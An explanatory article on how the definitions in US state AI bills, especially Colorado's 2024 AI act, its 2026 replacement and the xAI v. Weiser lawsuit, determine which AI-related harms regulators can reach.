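# How definitions in US state AI bills decide which harms regulators can reach

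## How a legal definition limits what a regulator can do

State legislatures have written much of the US law that deals specifically with artificial intelligence. *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025), a bulletin from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported 902 AI-related bills in 48 states that March. Some of the resulting laws govern software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Others govern chatbots, or the few companies that train the largest models. Each law applies only to the systems, companies and injuries that fit its definitions.

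In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad law on AI in decisions about people. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state repealed it and replaced it with a narrower act that starts on January 1, 2027. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to pressure from industry and the federal government. The new act dropped the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the yearly impact assessments and the risk-management programs. It relies mainly on giving the people affected notices, explanations and a chance of human review. It also rewrote the definitions that determine which systems its duties cover.

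### What a definition does

The Congressional Research Service (2018), which briefs Congress on legal questions, illustrates the problem with the rule "No vehicles in the park," which lawyers have debated for decades. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, baby strollers or drones. A park officer cannot fine a drone's owner until somebody decides whether a drone counts as a vehicle. Legislatures try to settle such questions in advance by defining the words they use, and the definition then replaces the everyday meaning.

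Courts follow a statute's definition of a term even when the result looks harsh. In *Digital Realty v. Somers*, a 2018 Supreme Court case, an employee who had reported suspected wrongdoing inside his company sued under a federal law that protects whistleblowers. He was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but Congress had defined the term as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he had not done. The Court ruled against him unanimously. The Congressional Research Service quotes the principle: "When a statute includes an explicit definition, we must follow that definition." The Court has made exceptions where following a definition would clash with the rest of a statute, but a regulator planning a lawsuit can't count on getting one. State courts generally do the same.

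### The five scope tests

A scope test is a condition in a law's definitions that a case must meet before the law's duties apply. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a survey of bills from 2023 and 2024, found that drafters usually set scope in five parts: what counts as AI, the area of life concerned, the system's role in the decision, the companies covered, and the exclusions. The survey treats the injury separately. But the injury limits a regulator as much as the other parts do, and exclusions mostly narrow one of those parts. It is therefore more useful to count the tests as technology, role, subject (the area of life), harm (the injury) and party (the companies covered).

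The technology test is the easiest to pass. Most drafters borrow a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They then exclude tools such as calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters.

Drafters have fought hardest over the role test, which sets how much a system must contribute to a decision. Rice and colleagues describe three thresholds. The lowest requires a system only to "facilitate" a decision, the middle one requires it to be a "substantial factor", and the highest requires it to be the "controlling factor". Industry groups object that the lowest threshold would cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Civil-rights groups answer that under the highest, a company could escape the law by having an employee approve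 whatever the software recommends. Companies found the middle threshold unclear, and civil-rights groups found it weak.

The subject test depends on what the decision is about. Bills usually use the phrase "consequential decision" for a decision about a person's access to, or terms for, listed goods. The lists nearly always cover education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Some lists are longer, such as the one in California's AB 2930, a 2024 bill that added utilities, criminal justice, adoption and voting.

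The harm test defines the injury the law is meant to prevent or remedy. In most of these bills, that injury is algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from using an AI system. Colorado's 2026 act instead bases its main consumer rights on an "adverse outcome", such as a denial or materially worse terms, whether or not the person belongs to a disfavored group.

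The last test, the party test, determines who can be held responsible and what state of mind the law requires. A developer makes or supplies the system, such as the vendor of a hiring tool, and a deployer uses it on people, such as an employer that buys the tool. One company can be both, and under many bills a deployer that substantially modifies a tool takes on a developer's duties. Drafters separate the roles because each company has only some of the relevant information. The vendor knows how it built and tested the tool but rarely sees it in use, while the employer sees the results and may know nothing about the training data.

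The harms a regulator can reach depend on the state of mind a law requires, as well as the roles it covers. Colorado's 2024 act required "reasonable care" against known or foreseeable risks, so carelessness was enough for a violation. The Texas bill that MultiState described required an intent to discriminate.

A regulator has no power under that statute unless the case passes all five tests.

### A résumé ranker and a hospital break-in

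Suppose a Denver employer receives 400 applications for a sales job. It buys software trained on past hires to score résumés, and its recruiter opens only the 140 highest-scoring ones. Applicants over 50 consistently score near the bottom.

This case meets every definition in a typical decision-based bill modeled on the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The software counts as an AI system because it infers scores from its inputs. The scores can change who gets an interview, which is enough to make them a substantial factor in a decision about employment, one of the areas the bill covers. Age is a protected trait, so the harm counts if the screening is unlawful under discrimination law. The employer is the deployer, the vendor is the developer, and either could have foreseen the pattern by testing for it. An attorney general could demand the companies' paperwork and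 take them to court.

Suppose an intruder uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, writes the attack code with its help, and locks the patient records. Surgeons cancel operations and ambulances divert to other towns. The model is an AI system, so it meets the technology test. The intruder relied on its output when choosing how to attack, so it arguably played a substantial role in a decision.

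The case fails the subject test. Every list includes health care, which the attack plainly disrupted, but the listed item is a decision about somebody's access to health care, and the intruder made no decision about any particular patient. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is more explicit, since it covers a decision or action "made about a consumer". The attack would not count as a consequential decision however many operations were cancelled because of it. The discrimination-based harm test would be a further obstacle, because the outage affected patients of every age and race alike.

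The kind of model involved helps explain the mismatch. A résumé ranker does one job, and its vendor sells it for that purpose. The intruder probably used a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and isn't sold for any one kind of decision. Some states regulate the largest of these, called frontier models, separately, according to the computing power used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. That statute concerns mass casualties and very large losses rather than decisions about individuals. The break-in would still have failed the subject test if the intruder had handed all of it to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps by acting on software, accounts or other systems.

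### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

One distinction in the harm test is enough to decide many cases. Suppose 200 of the Denver applicants are under 40 and 200 are 40 or older. The software advances 100 of the younger applicants (50 percent) and 40 of the older ones (20 percent), so an older applicant is two-fifths as likely to advance as a younger one.

Those numbers could have two causes. The employer may have set the software to subtract points for age. That would be disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Or the software may have no data on age but give higher scores for experience with programs released in the past five years, which fewer older applicants list. That would be disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

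Civil-rights law has a rule of thumb for the second kind, the "four-fifths" rule, which treats it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's. Federal agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnic group, but the arithmetic works for any trait. Here the figure is 40 percent, but Rice and colleagues point out that disparate impact is not automatically unlawful under existing law. It leads to a further inquiry, in which the employer can try to justify the practice.

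A regulator therefore needs different evidence for disparate impact and disparate treatment. It can start a disparate-impact case with selection records. To prove disparate treatment, an attorney general needs evidence of the company's reasons, from emails, settings or testimony, and that evidence may not exist if the software learned its own scoring rule. A statute limited to intentional discrimination would cover the employer that deducted points for age but not the one that rewarded recent software, even though the same 160 older applicants lost out in both cases.

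### Who enforces these laws, and what other law covers

In most of the bills that Rice and colleagues reviewed, only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. Consumer and civil-rights groups consider private lawsuits essential to holding companies accountable, while industry groups fear there would be too many of them. Legislators have mostly sided with industry.

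Under Colorado's 2026 act, a company gets notice and 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Clear wording matters more with so few added staff for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing and insurance, because every dispute over whether a company is covered takes time that the office could spend on the violation.

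A harm that falls outside an AI law's definitions may still be illegal under other laws. Colorado's 2026 act preserves existing rights and remedies, including those under anti-discrimination, consumer-protection and product-liability law. A company cannot defend itself by arguing that it complied with the AI statute or that software was involved in the decision. Older job applicants may therefore have a claim under employment-discrimination law regardless of what the AI statute covers. Several states have relied on existing law without passing a new statute. Some have issued guidance on how their civil-rights laws apply to AI, according to a handout from the New Mexico Legislature (2025).

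In the hospital case, the intruder could be prosecuted under computer-crime law if the police found them. Holding the model's developer liable would be harder. Consumer-protection law could apply if the company had misled customers about its safeguards. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, might support a claim that the model was defective or that its release was careless, but the plaintiff would have to connect the developer's conduct to damage that a criminal chose to inflict.

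These older laws also tend to apply after someone has been harmed. An AI statute can require documentation before a tool is used, notice to the people it will be used to evaluate, and human review of decisions that go against them. A harm that falls outside the statute's definitions may still lead to a prosecution or a damages award, but the statute won't have required anyone to look for it beforehand.

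### Where the shared vocabulary came from

AI bills took most of this language from existing law. The list of subjects follows the sectors that civil-rights law already covered, especially employment, housing and credit. The practice of explaining unfavorable decisions also comes from credit law. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell that person and identify the reporting agency. Colorado's 2026 act builds on federal credit law by letting a lender use its federal credit notice as the state notice if it contains what both laws require.

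The idea of a decision important enough to regulate came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut used versions of that phrase in their privacy laws to define which profiling (automated evaluation of people from their data) a consumer may refuse. Colorado's 2024 AI law then used nearly the same phrase to define a "consequential decision".

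The EU's AI Act of 2024 also has a "high-risk" category. Two exclusions in Colorado's 2024 law, for narrow procedural tasks and for tools that detect departures from past decision patterns, match the European text almost phrase for phrase. American drafters took the label but kept mainly the part of the category that covers decisions about individuals. The European category also includes systems that involve no such decisions, such as safety components in power and water supply.

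A network of legislators spread the wording from state to state. Its central figure was James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator whose Senate Bill 2 introduced "substantial factor" in 2024, shortly before Colorado adopted the term. In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the members said they had worked together since 2022 and promised draft model bills for the 2025 sessions. The signers included Maroney, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, and Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado acts. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the policy organization that convened it until early 2025.

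By March 2025, MultiState had counted about two dozen bills that drew on this shared text. The handout from the New Mexico Legislature counted 18 for 2025 and described legislators as "copying one another". Sharing text meant that no state had to draft alone, but also that any harm missing from the common definitions was missing in every state that used them. By October 2025, only Colorado's bill, passed in 2024, had become law.

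## Colorado's 2024 law: "high-risk" systems and "algorithmic discrimination"

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024. Its duties were due to start on February 1, 2026, but never took effect. The definitions are still worth reading because bills in other states used much of the same text, and because the AI company xAI and the federal government later centered a lawsuit on them. The enrolled text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), begins with 12 defined terms, four of which determined most of what the attorney general could have reached.

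### The four main definitions

Using an AI system amounted to algorithmic discrimination if it led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantaged people because of a protected trait. The act listed age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status and any other classification that state or federal law protects. Perceived traits counted as well as actual ones, so the definition could cover an applicant whom a screening tool wrongly marked as disabled.

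The word "impact" in this definition covered disparate impact, so the attorney general would not have needed to prove intent. "Unlawful" limited the definition to differences between groups that the law forbids. The legislature did not specify which law, or what should happen where a listed trait, such as limited proficiency in English, had no protection under any other statute.

The definition had three exceptions. A company could test its own system for bias, or use a system for the "sole purpose" of widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The third exception was for private clubs.

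The law defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer gets something in one of eight listed categories, or on its cost or terms. The categories, which nearly all such bills cover, ranged from employment and housing to legal services. "Consumer" meant any Colorado resident, including job applicants and patients.

An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making such a decision and was capable of altering the outcome, and the attorney general would not have had to show that it did. In an amendment that the Colorado General Assembly considered in 2024, the definition ended there. The enacted version also included any use of AI to generate content, a decision, a prediction or a recommendation "concerning a consumer" that somebody then uses as a basis for the decision. Industry's complaints about breadth mostly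 concern that addition.

A high-risk system was any AI system that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. The legislature excluded systems intended for a "narrow procedural task" and some tools that look for departures from past decisions. It also listed 18 technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, firewalls, spreadsheets and video games, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Read literally, this list excluded nothing, because a technology that did neither was already outside the definition. The list probably served mainly to reassure the companies that sell those products.

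The last item on that list excluded chat systems that communicate with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions and make referrals or recommendations, provided that an accepted use policy prohibited generating "discriminatory or harmful" content. A company had to have the policy but did not have to show that the chatbot followed it. The policy made little difference because the "unless" clause applied here as well. A chatbot that told a landlord which applicants to reject was high-risk even with a strict policy, while one that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself was not high-risk even without a policy.

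### What "high-risk" depended on

The definitions build on one another. To decide whether a system was high-risk, the attorney general would have started with the person affected and asked in turn whether the decision concerned one of the eight subjects, whether it had a material effect, and how the AI output contributed to it. Most duties applied only if there was also a risk of algorithmic discrimination.

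The law classified a system as high-risk based on its use in listed decisions, not on what the model could do. A landlord's 30-line program that learned from past tenants how to rank new applicants would have been high-risk, even if it only ever ranked a dozen people. A model able to find security flaws in hospital networks would have become high-risk only when somebody used it in a listed decision. If a bank used it to help assess loan applications, the bank and the developer would have had to take care that it did not discriminate among borrowers, but neither would have had to examine its ability to break into hospital networks.

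Colorado's act classed a system as "high-risk" if it contributed to a decision about certain matters, such as housing. In ordinary speech, the term suggests some combination of how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The act had no threshold for computing power, no test for dangerous capabilities, and no measure of how many people a failure might kill or how much it might cost.

### What companies would have had to do

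Suppose a Denver property manager with 80 employees licenses a program that scores rental applicants. The law would have required the vendor to take "reasonable care" to guard applicants against any risk of algorithmic discrimination that it knew about, or could reasonably have foreseen, from the program's intended and contracted uses. The vendor would have had to give the property manager a summary of the training data, the program's limits, how it tested the program for bias, and instructions for monitoring it. It would also have had to publish a statement on its website about how it managed the risk of discrimination.

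The property manager had a separate duty of reasonable care and also had to maintain a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment. The risk-management program's adequacy depended partly on published standards, such as the AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The impact assessment had to be repeated every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system. It had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance measures and monitoring, and assess whether its use risked algorithmic discrimination. A firm with fewer than 50 full-time employees was exempt from both requirements if it did not train the system on its own data and met some other conditions.

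Applicants would have been told about the program before the decision. If it contributed to a rejection, the applicant would have been entitled to the main reasons, including how much the score contributed and where its data came from. The applicant could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible.

If the property manager discovered that the program had discriminated, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. The vendor had the same deadline to notify the attorney general and its other known customers after its own testing showed that the program had discriminated or probably had, or after a customer sent it a credible report of discrimination. The attorney general could demand the companies' records and was the only person who could sue under the act. In court, a company that had followed the act's requirements was presumed to have used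 reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed its own violation while following a recognized risk framework.

These duties would have required companies to look for discriminatory denials in advance. The act did less about mistakes that affected everyone alike. If the program confused two people with the same name, the rejected applicant could have corrected the record and appealed, but the act didn't require the vendor to take care to prevent such mix-ups.

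The law required almost nothing where a harm involved no listed decision. A company offering any AI system meant to interact with consumers had to disclose that the system was AI, unless that was obvious. The developer of a high-risk system also had to tell deployers about its "known harmful or inappropriate uses", whether or not they involved discrimination. For a general-purpose model, the developer might have included a paragraph on hacking or fraud in the documentation, which the attorney general could have requested. The developer would not have had to do anything to prevent those uses.

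### Whether the maker of a general-purpose model was a developer

An early version of the bill would have required developers of general-purpose models to create and maintain specified documentation, according to its summary (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Legislators dropped the provision, and the term "general purpose model" does not appear in the enacted text.

Dropping it did not exempt the companies. The act defined a developer as anyone doing business in Colorado who develops, or intentionally and substantially modifies, an AI system. That definition covered a company that trained a general-purpose model and sold it in the state. It could also cover a firm that adapted somebody else's model for hiring, if the change created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. But nearly all of a developer's duties applied only if the system was high-risk, and whether a general-purpose model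 was high-risk depended on how customers used it.

xAI took the position that its model, Grok, qualified. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company wrote that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting, and that businesses in health care and legal services already used it to help make decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks. xAI needed the act to cover it, since otherwise it would have had no right to sue, and for that purpose it only had to show that its conduct was "arguably" covered. No court has decided the point.

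Even if Grok was high-risk, the law limited a developer's duty of care to the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. xAI's terms for the consumer version of Grok forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people's credit, jobs, housing and similar matters. If a recruiter had used that version to reject applicants anyway, xAI could have argued that it neither intended nor contracted for the use. The terms for business customers contain no such express ban, and xAI told the court that it was pursuing customers in lending, insurance and housing. xAI would most likely have owed a much broader duty of care for the business version than for the consumer app.

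Software companies wanted a clearer way to fall outside the act. In a marked-up copy, their trade association, BSA (2024), proposed making "high-risk" depend on a system's intended purpose. A company selling a general-purpose model could then say that it was not intended for consequential decisions. The change would have removed the uncertainty for developers, but it would also have removed the act's protections for people rejected for jobs with the help of such a model, which employers increasingly use to screen applicants.

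### Objections that the act was too broad, or too weak

Polis attached a statement of reservations when he signed the bill. He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reconsider that choice before the act took effect. He also worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation, as did the US Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association.

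Polis made the point about intent sound more clear-cut than it is. Federal employment law already allows claims for disparate impact, and xAI itself cites one pending against Workday, which makes hiring software. xAI's complaint also describes existing law in two ways that are hard to reconcile. xAI describes federal and state statutes as aimed at intentional discrimination when it argues that Colorado went too far, but when it argues that the act would bring little benefit, it says federal statutes already prohibit discriminatory outcomes in the same areas. If the second description is right, "impact" exposed employers to little that was new. The new part was the duty on both employers and their vendors to look for the problem before anyone complained.

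xAI had a stronger case about "substantial factor". It gave the example of a judge who uses AI to build a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants, with their law schools and grades. The spreadsheet is content, and the judge uses it as a basis for hiring, yet it adds no bias to the decision. A defender of the act could answer that copying grades into columns is a narrow procedural task, and that an accurate copy is not capable of altering the outcome. But the legislature never defined "narrow procedural task", and a court might have read the sentence about "any use" as overriding the rest of the definition. xAI's other examples are mixed. A standard set of AI-written interview questions doesn't concern any particular consumer, so the sentence would not have covered it. An AI summary of an applicant's writing sample would have counted, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't, since a careless summary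 can cost someone a job.

Other critics considered the act too weak. It used the "substantial factor" threshold, which civil-rights groups found weak in other bills, and barred the private lawsuits that they and consumer groups wanted. The exemptions were also generous. Insurers already subject to Colorado's separate statute on their use of algorithms were automatically in full compliance, as were banks whose examiners applied equivalent rules. Companies could withhold trade secrets from the people they had turned down.

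Some of these provisions are defensible. The insurance statute imposes its own requirements, a company claiming an exemption had to prove that it qualified, and a company that withheld information had to tell the consumer so and explain why. The reliance on self-reporting is harder to defend. A rejected tenant cannot see a pattern across applicants from a single rejection, so the attorney general would often have had to learn of discrimination from the company responsible for it.

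### Failed amendments and a delay

Within weeks, in June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, announced that they wanted to revise the act. The following spring Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, another original sponsor, introduced an unsuccessful bill that would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that violates an existing anti-discrimination law. This change would have settled the doubt about "unlawful". The bill would also have exempted developers who release their models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) for anyone to use.

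On May 5, 2025, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats asked legislators to postpone the act until January 2027. News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* lists the other four as Senator Michael Bennet, Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, and Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston. In August, Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic". Polis called a special session that month, and lawmakers considered replacing most of the act with lighter disclosure rules. They could agree only to move the start date to June 30, 2026, and left the definitions unchanged.

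In October Polis convened a working group. The draft it published on March 17, 2026, dropped the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and required less disclosure from developers.

### The December 2025 executive order

By then the federal government had singled out the act. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he argued that state laws were burdening AI companies and building "ideological bias" into their models. His example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. He wrote that the ban might push AI models into giving "false results" so that no protected group would experience a "differential treatment or impact".

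That quotation omits the first word of the act's phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Because of that word, an accurate output that led to a lawful disparity was not algorithmic discrimination. The worry still has some basis, because a vendor can't know in advance which disparities a court will find unlawful and might adjust its outputs as a precaution.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on indirect pressure. He told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose certain remaining funds from a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. One condition was a binding promise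 not to enforce the AI law while receiving the money. The order also started work on overriding state laws through federal agencies and, eventually, Congress.

In their proposal for Congress, Trump's advisers were not to recommend overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions did not cover Colorado's act because it dealt with hiring, lending and housing decisions by private companies.

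Colorado's officials objected to the threat but did not defend the act as it stood. Weiser had already written to congressional leaders to protest the possible loss of federal funds, and he conceded in the letter that the law needed improvement, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). Polis had at first supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws and still wanted a national framework, as Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported, but he hoped a new state bill would get the law right in 2026. Advocates defended state laws more fully. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center argued that, with Congress unwilling to act, states were essential to stop AI from "unleashing digital redlining".

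It is hard to tell how much the order contributed to the repeal, because the governor and the attorney general had both wanted major changes well before Trump signed it.

### xAI v. Weiser

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, 82 days before the act was due to start. It made six constitutional claims: two under the First Amendment, two about burdens on interstate commerce, one that the act was too vague, and one that it denied equal protection. The definition of algorithmic discrimination was central to most of them.

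xAI objected mainly to the exception for diversity, arguing that Colorado had banned discrimination it disliked while allowing discrimination it favored. The company argued that this was viewpoint discrimination, which the First Amendment forbids, and a racial preference like those the Supreme Court rejected in its 2023 ruling on Harvard's admissions. xAI said a developer that tuned its model to increase diversity would escape liability under the act, while Grok would be fully subject to it.

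The exception was narrow because it applied only where the "sole purpose" was to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and a company that offers a general-purpose model has many purposes. Widening a pool is also different from choosing people from it. A company that used the exception would still have had to obey every other civil-rights law. But the legislature did not define "diversity" or "historical discrimination" and wrote no findings to justify treating them differently, which would have made the exception harder to defend in court.

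xAI also attacked the word "impact". It argued that the definition covered statistical imbalances that nobody intended, and that preventing them would mean retraining Grok or restricting its answers. Since xAI regards those answers as speech, it called this compelled speech. The argument gives little weight to "unlawful", for the same reason that Trump's did. As for vagueness, xAI asked who must do the perceiving when a trait is "perceived", how unlawful "treatment" differs from "impact", and whether "historical discrimination" goes back to the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. The question about treatment and impact has a familiar answer in civil-rights law, but the one about history does not.

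xAI also argued that the act regulated speech according to its content, which courts rarely allow, because it applied when a model's output affected hiring or credit but not when the output concerned protein folding or computer code. If judges accept this argument, any law limited to a list of subjects, such as a few important kinds of decision, would be easier to strike down. The argument's strength largely depends on whether a score or summary that an employer uses to reject someone is speech or just part of the conduct of hiring. Employment law has always applied to one subject and is not generally considered censorship.

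The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join an equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. Colorado did not object, and the judge allowed the intervention the same day. The department argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department predicted that companies would adjust their systems to eliminate disparities until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

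Also on April 24, the parties asked the court to halt enforcement, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later without ruling on whether the act was constitutional. Under his order, Weiser may not bring a case or open an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would temporarily ban enforcement, but xAI has yet to request one. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI. The protection also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session, so it applies to SB 26-189, the May 2026 act on tools that "materially influence" a decision.

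xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to ask for the injunction. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* shows that his office filed draft rules on August 11, 2026, scheduled a hearing for October 26, and must finish before January 1, 2027. As of November 16, the case was still open, xAI had not filed its request, and the latest entry on the docket, from October 2, concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The 2026 act will therefore probably take effect while the attorney general is still unable to investigate anyone under it. The judge's order allows xAI to amend its complaint, and it will need to, because the duty of care that it spent most of its 75 pages attacking no longer exists.

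## Colorado's 2026 rewrite: tools that "materially influence" a decision

The 2026 act grew out of a draft that Governor Polis's working group published in March. Polis strongly supported the draft, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes An Updated Framework* (2026), a law-firm bulletin. The 2024 act would have made companies manage the risk of discrimination in advance. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as closer to a state privacy law. Under the draft, a company would tell people that it used an automated tool, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days, and let them request human review. The bill that legislators passed on May 9 included several of the group's recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

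### Old and new wording

The rewrite drops the terms "high-risk" and "algorithmic discrimination." Its central term is now automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and its duties apply to ADMT that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's new definitions with the ones they replaced.

| Scope test | 2024 act | 2026 act |
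|---|---|---|
| Technology | A machine-based system that infers its outputs from its inputs | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual |
| Role | "Substantial factor": assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome, or generates content about the person that somebody uses as a basis for it | "Materially influence": a non-de minimis factor in the decision that affects the outcome |
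| Subject | Eight categories | Seven covered domains |
| Harm | Algorithmic discrimination | An adverse outcome, for the explanation, correction and review; none for the advance notice |
| Party | Developers and deployers, both with a duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers, both with duties to inform; developers only for certain uses |

The technology test no longer depends on artificial intelligence. A lender's program can be ADMT even if it only applies a fixed formula to income and debt, because it processes personal data and computes a result. The personal-data requirement excludes little in hiring or lending, since it is hard to score applicants without data about them. It would exclude a model that only searches computer code for security flaws, but the subject test would exclude that model anyway because it makes no decisions about people.

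The act also excludes 14 technologies by name, including calculators, databases, firewalls and spam filters. The 2024 list had almost no effect because a technology lost its exclusion once it contributed to a listed decision. The new list drops that condition, though it covers spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and contain no machine learning. A landlord could now argue that an affordability calculator is a "calculator" even when it rejects applicants. A judge might disagree, but the list does not rule out that argument.

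To meet the role test, the attorney general formerly had to show only that an output was capable of altering the outcome, but must now show that it affected the outcome. "De minimis" in law means too small to matter, and the act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". The rewrite also removed the sentence about AI-generated content that had drawn most of industry's complaints about breadth.

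xAI had objected that the old wording covered a judge's AI-built spreadsheet of clerkship applicants. The new act excludes any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. That takes care of the spreadsheet, and of AI summaries of writing samples too, although a careless summary can cost someone a job as easily as a low score can. A vendor might be tempted to drop the score and have its software write "limited evidence of leadership" in a summary instead. Whether that is still only a summary will matter a good deal.

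### Which decisions count

The rewrite removes legal services from the list of subjects. A legal-aid office that uses software to choose which eviction cases to take therefore has no duties under the act toward the tenants it turns down, even though the act applies to nonprofits. Housing now means leasing or buying residential real estate in Colorado. Employment means work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", so the act probably doesn't cover a delivery company's decision to drop an independent contractor because of a score. Legislators expanded one item, essential government services, which now also names public benefits, including decisions about renewing them.

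The remaining domains are education, finance and lending, health care, and insurance, but exemptions narrow the last two. Health-care providers and insurers that are "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are exempt from almost all of the requirements unless the decision concerns employment. A Colorado hospital that used a score to decide which patients to call back would only have to give them a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. It would have to disclose more if software determined who qualified for financial assistance. Insurers subject to the state's separate statute on algorithms are automatically in compliance for their insurance business, as they were under the 2024 act.

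Pricing decisions are also harder for regulators to reach. The 2024 act covered decisions with a material effect on the cost or terms of a loan. Under the new act, a difference in price counts if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny a person's access, or to "fundamentally alter" it. Suppose a bank's software charges one borrower 9 percent interest and similar borrowers 7 percent. If the borrower takes the loan anyway, the bank can argue that it never limited access to credit.

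The attorney general's office seems to read this part of the definition broadly. In one example from the August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a landlord's software sets a security deposit of $2,500 for a three-bedroom apartment. Other tenants have paid deposits of $1,500 to $2,500 for units of the same size. Under the draft, the higher deposit is an adverse outcome that the landlord must explain, even though nothing in the example indicates that the tenant lost the apartment.

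The legislature then listed activities that are never consequential decisions, including advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation. If software shows a job advertisement only to people under 40, older workers may never learn that the job exists, but the act does not count showing the advertisement this way as a consequential decision about them.

Cybersecurity and fraud prevention are also on the list. The draft rules include a sample notice from a bank that has closed a customer's checking account. The bank would owe that notice if it acted on a model's prediction that the customer was likely to overdraw, but probably not if it acted on a fraud alert, even though the customer loses the account either way. A detailed explanation could teach a thief how to avoid the next fraud check, but another section already lets companies withhold information that would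 compromise legally required fraud-prevention programs. Legislators could have relied on that section and still let honest customers appeal to a person.

### What the act means for general-purpose models

Two provisions largely determine whether the maker of a general-purpose model has any duties. One excludes some chat systems from the definition of ADMT. The other limits a developer's duties when its product meets that definition.

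The chat exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. It applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision. The technology must also have an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in such a decision.

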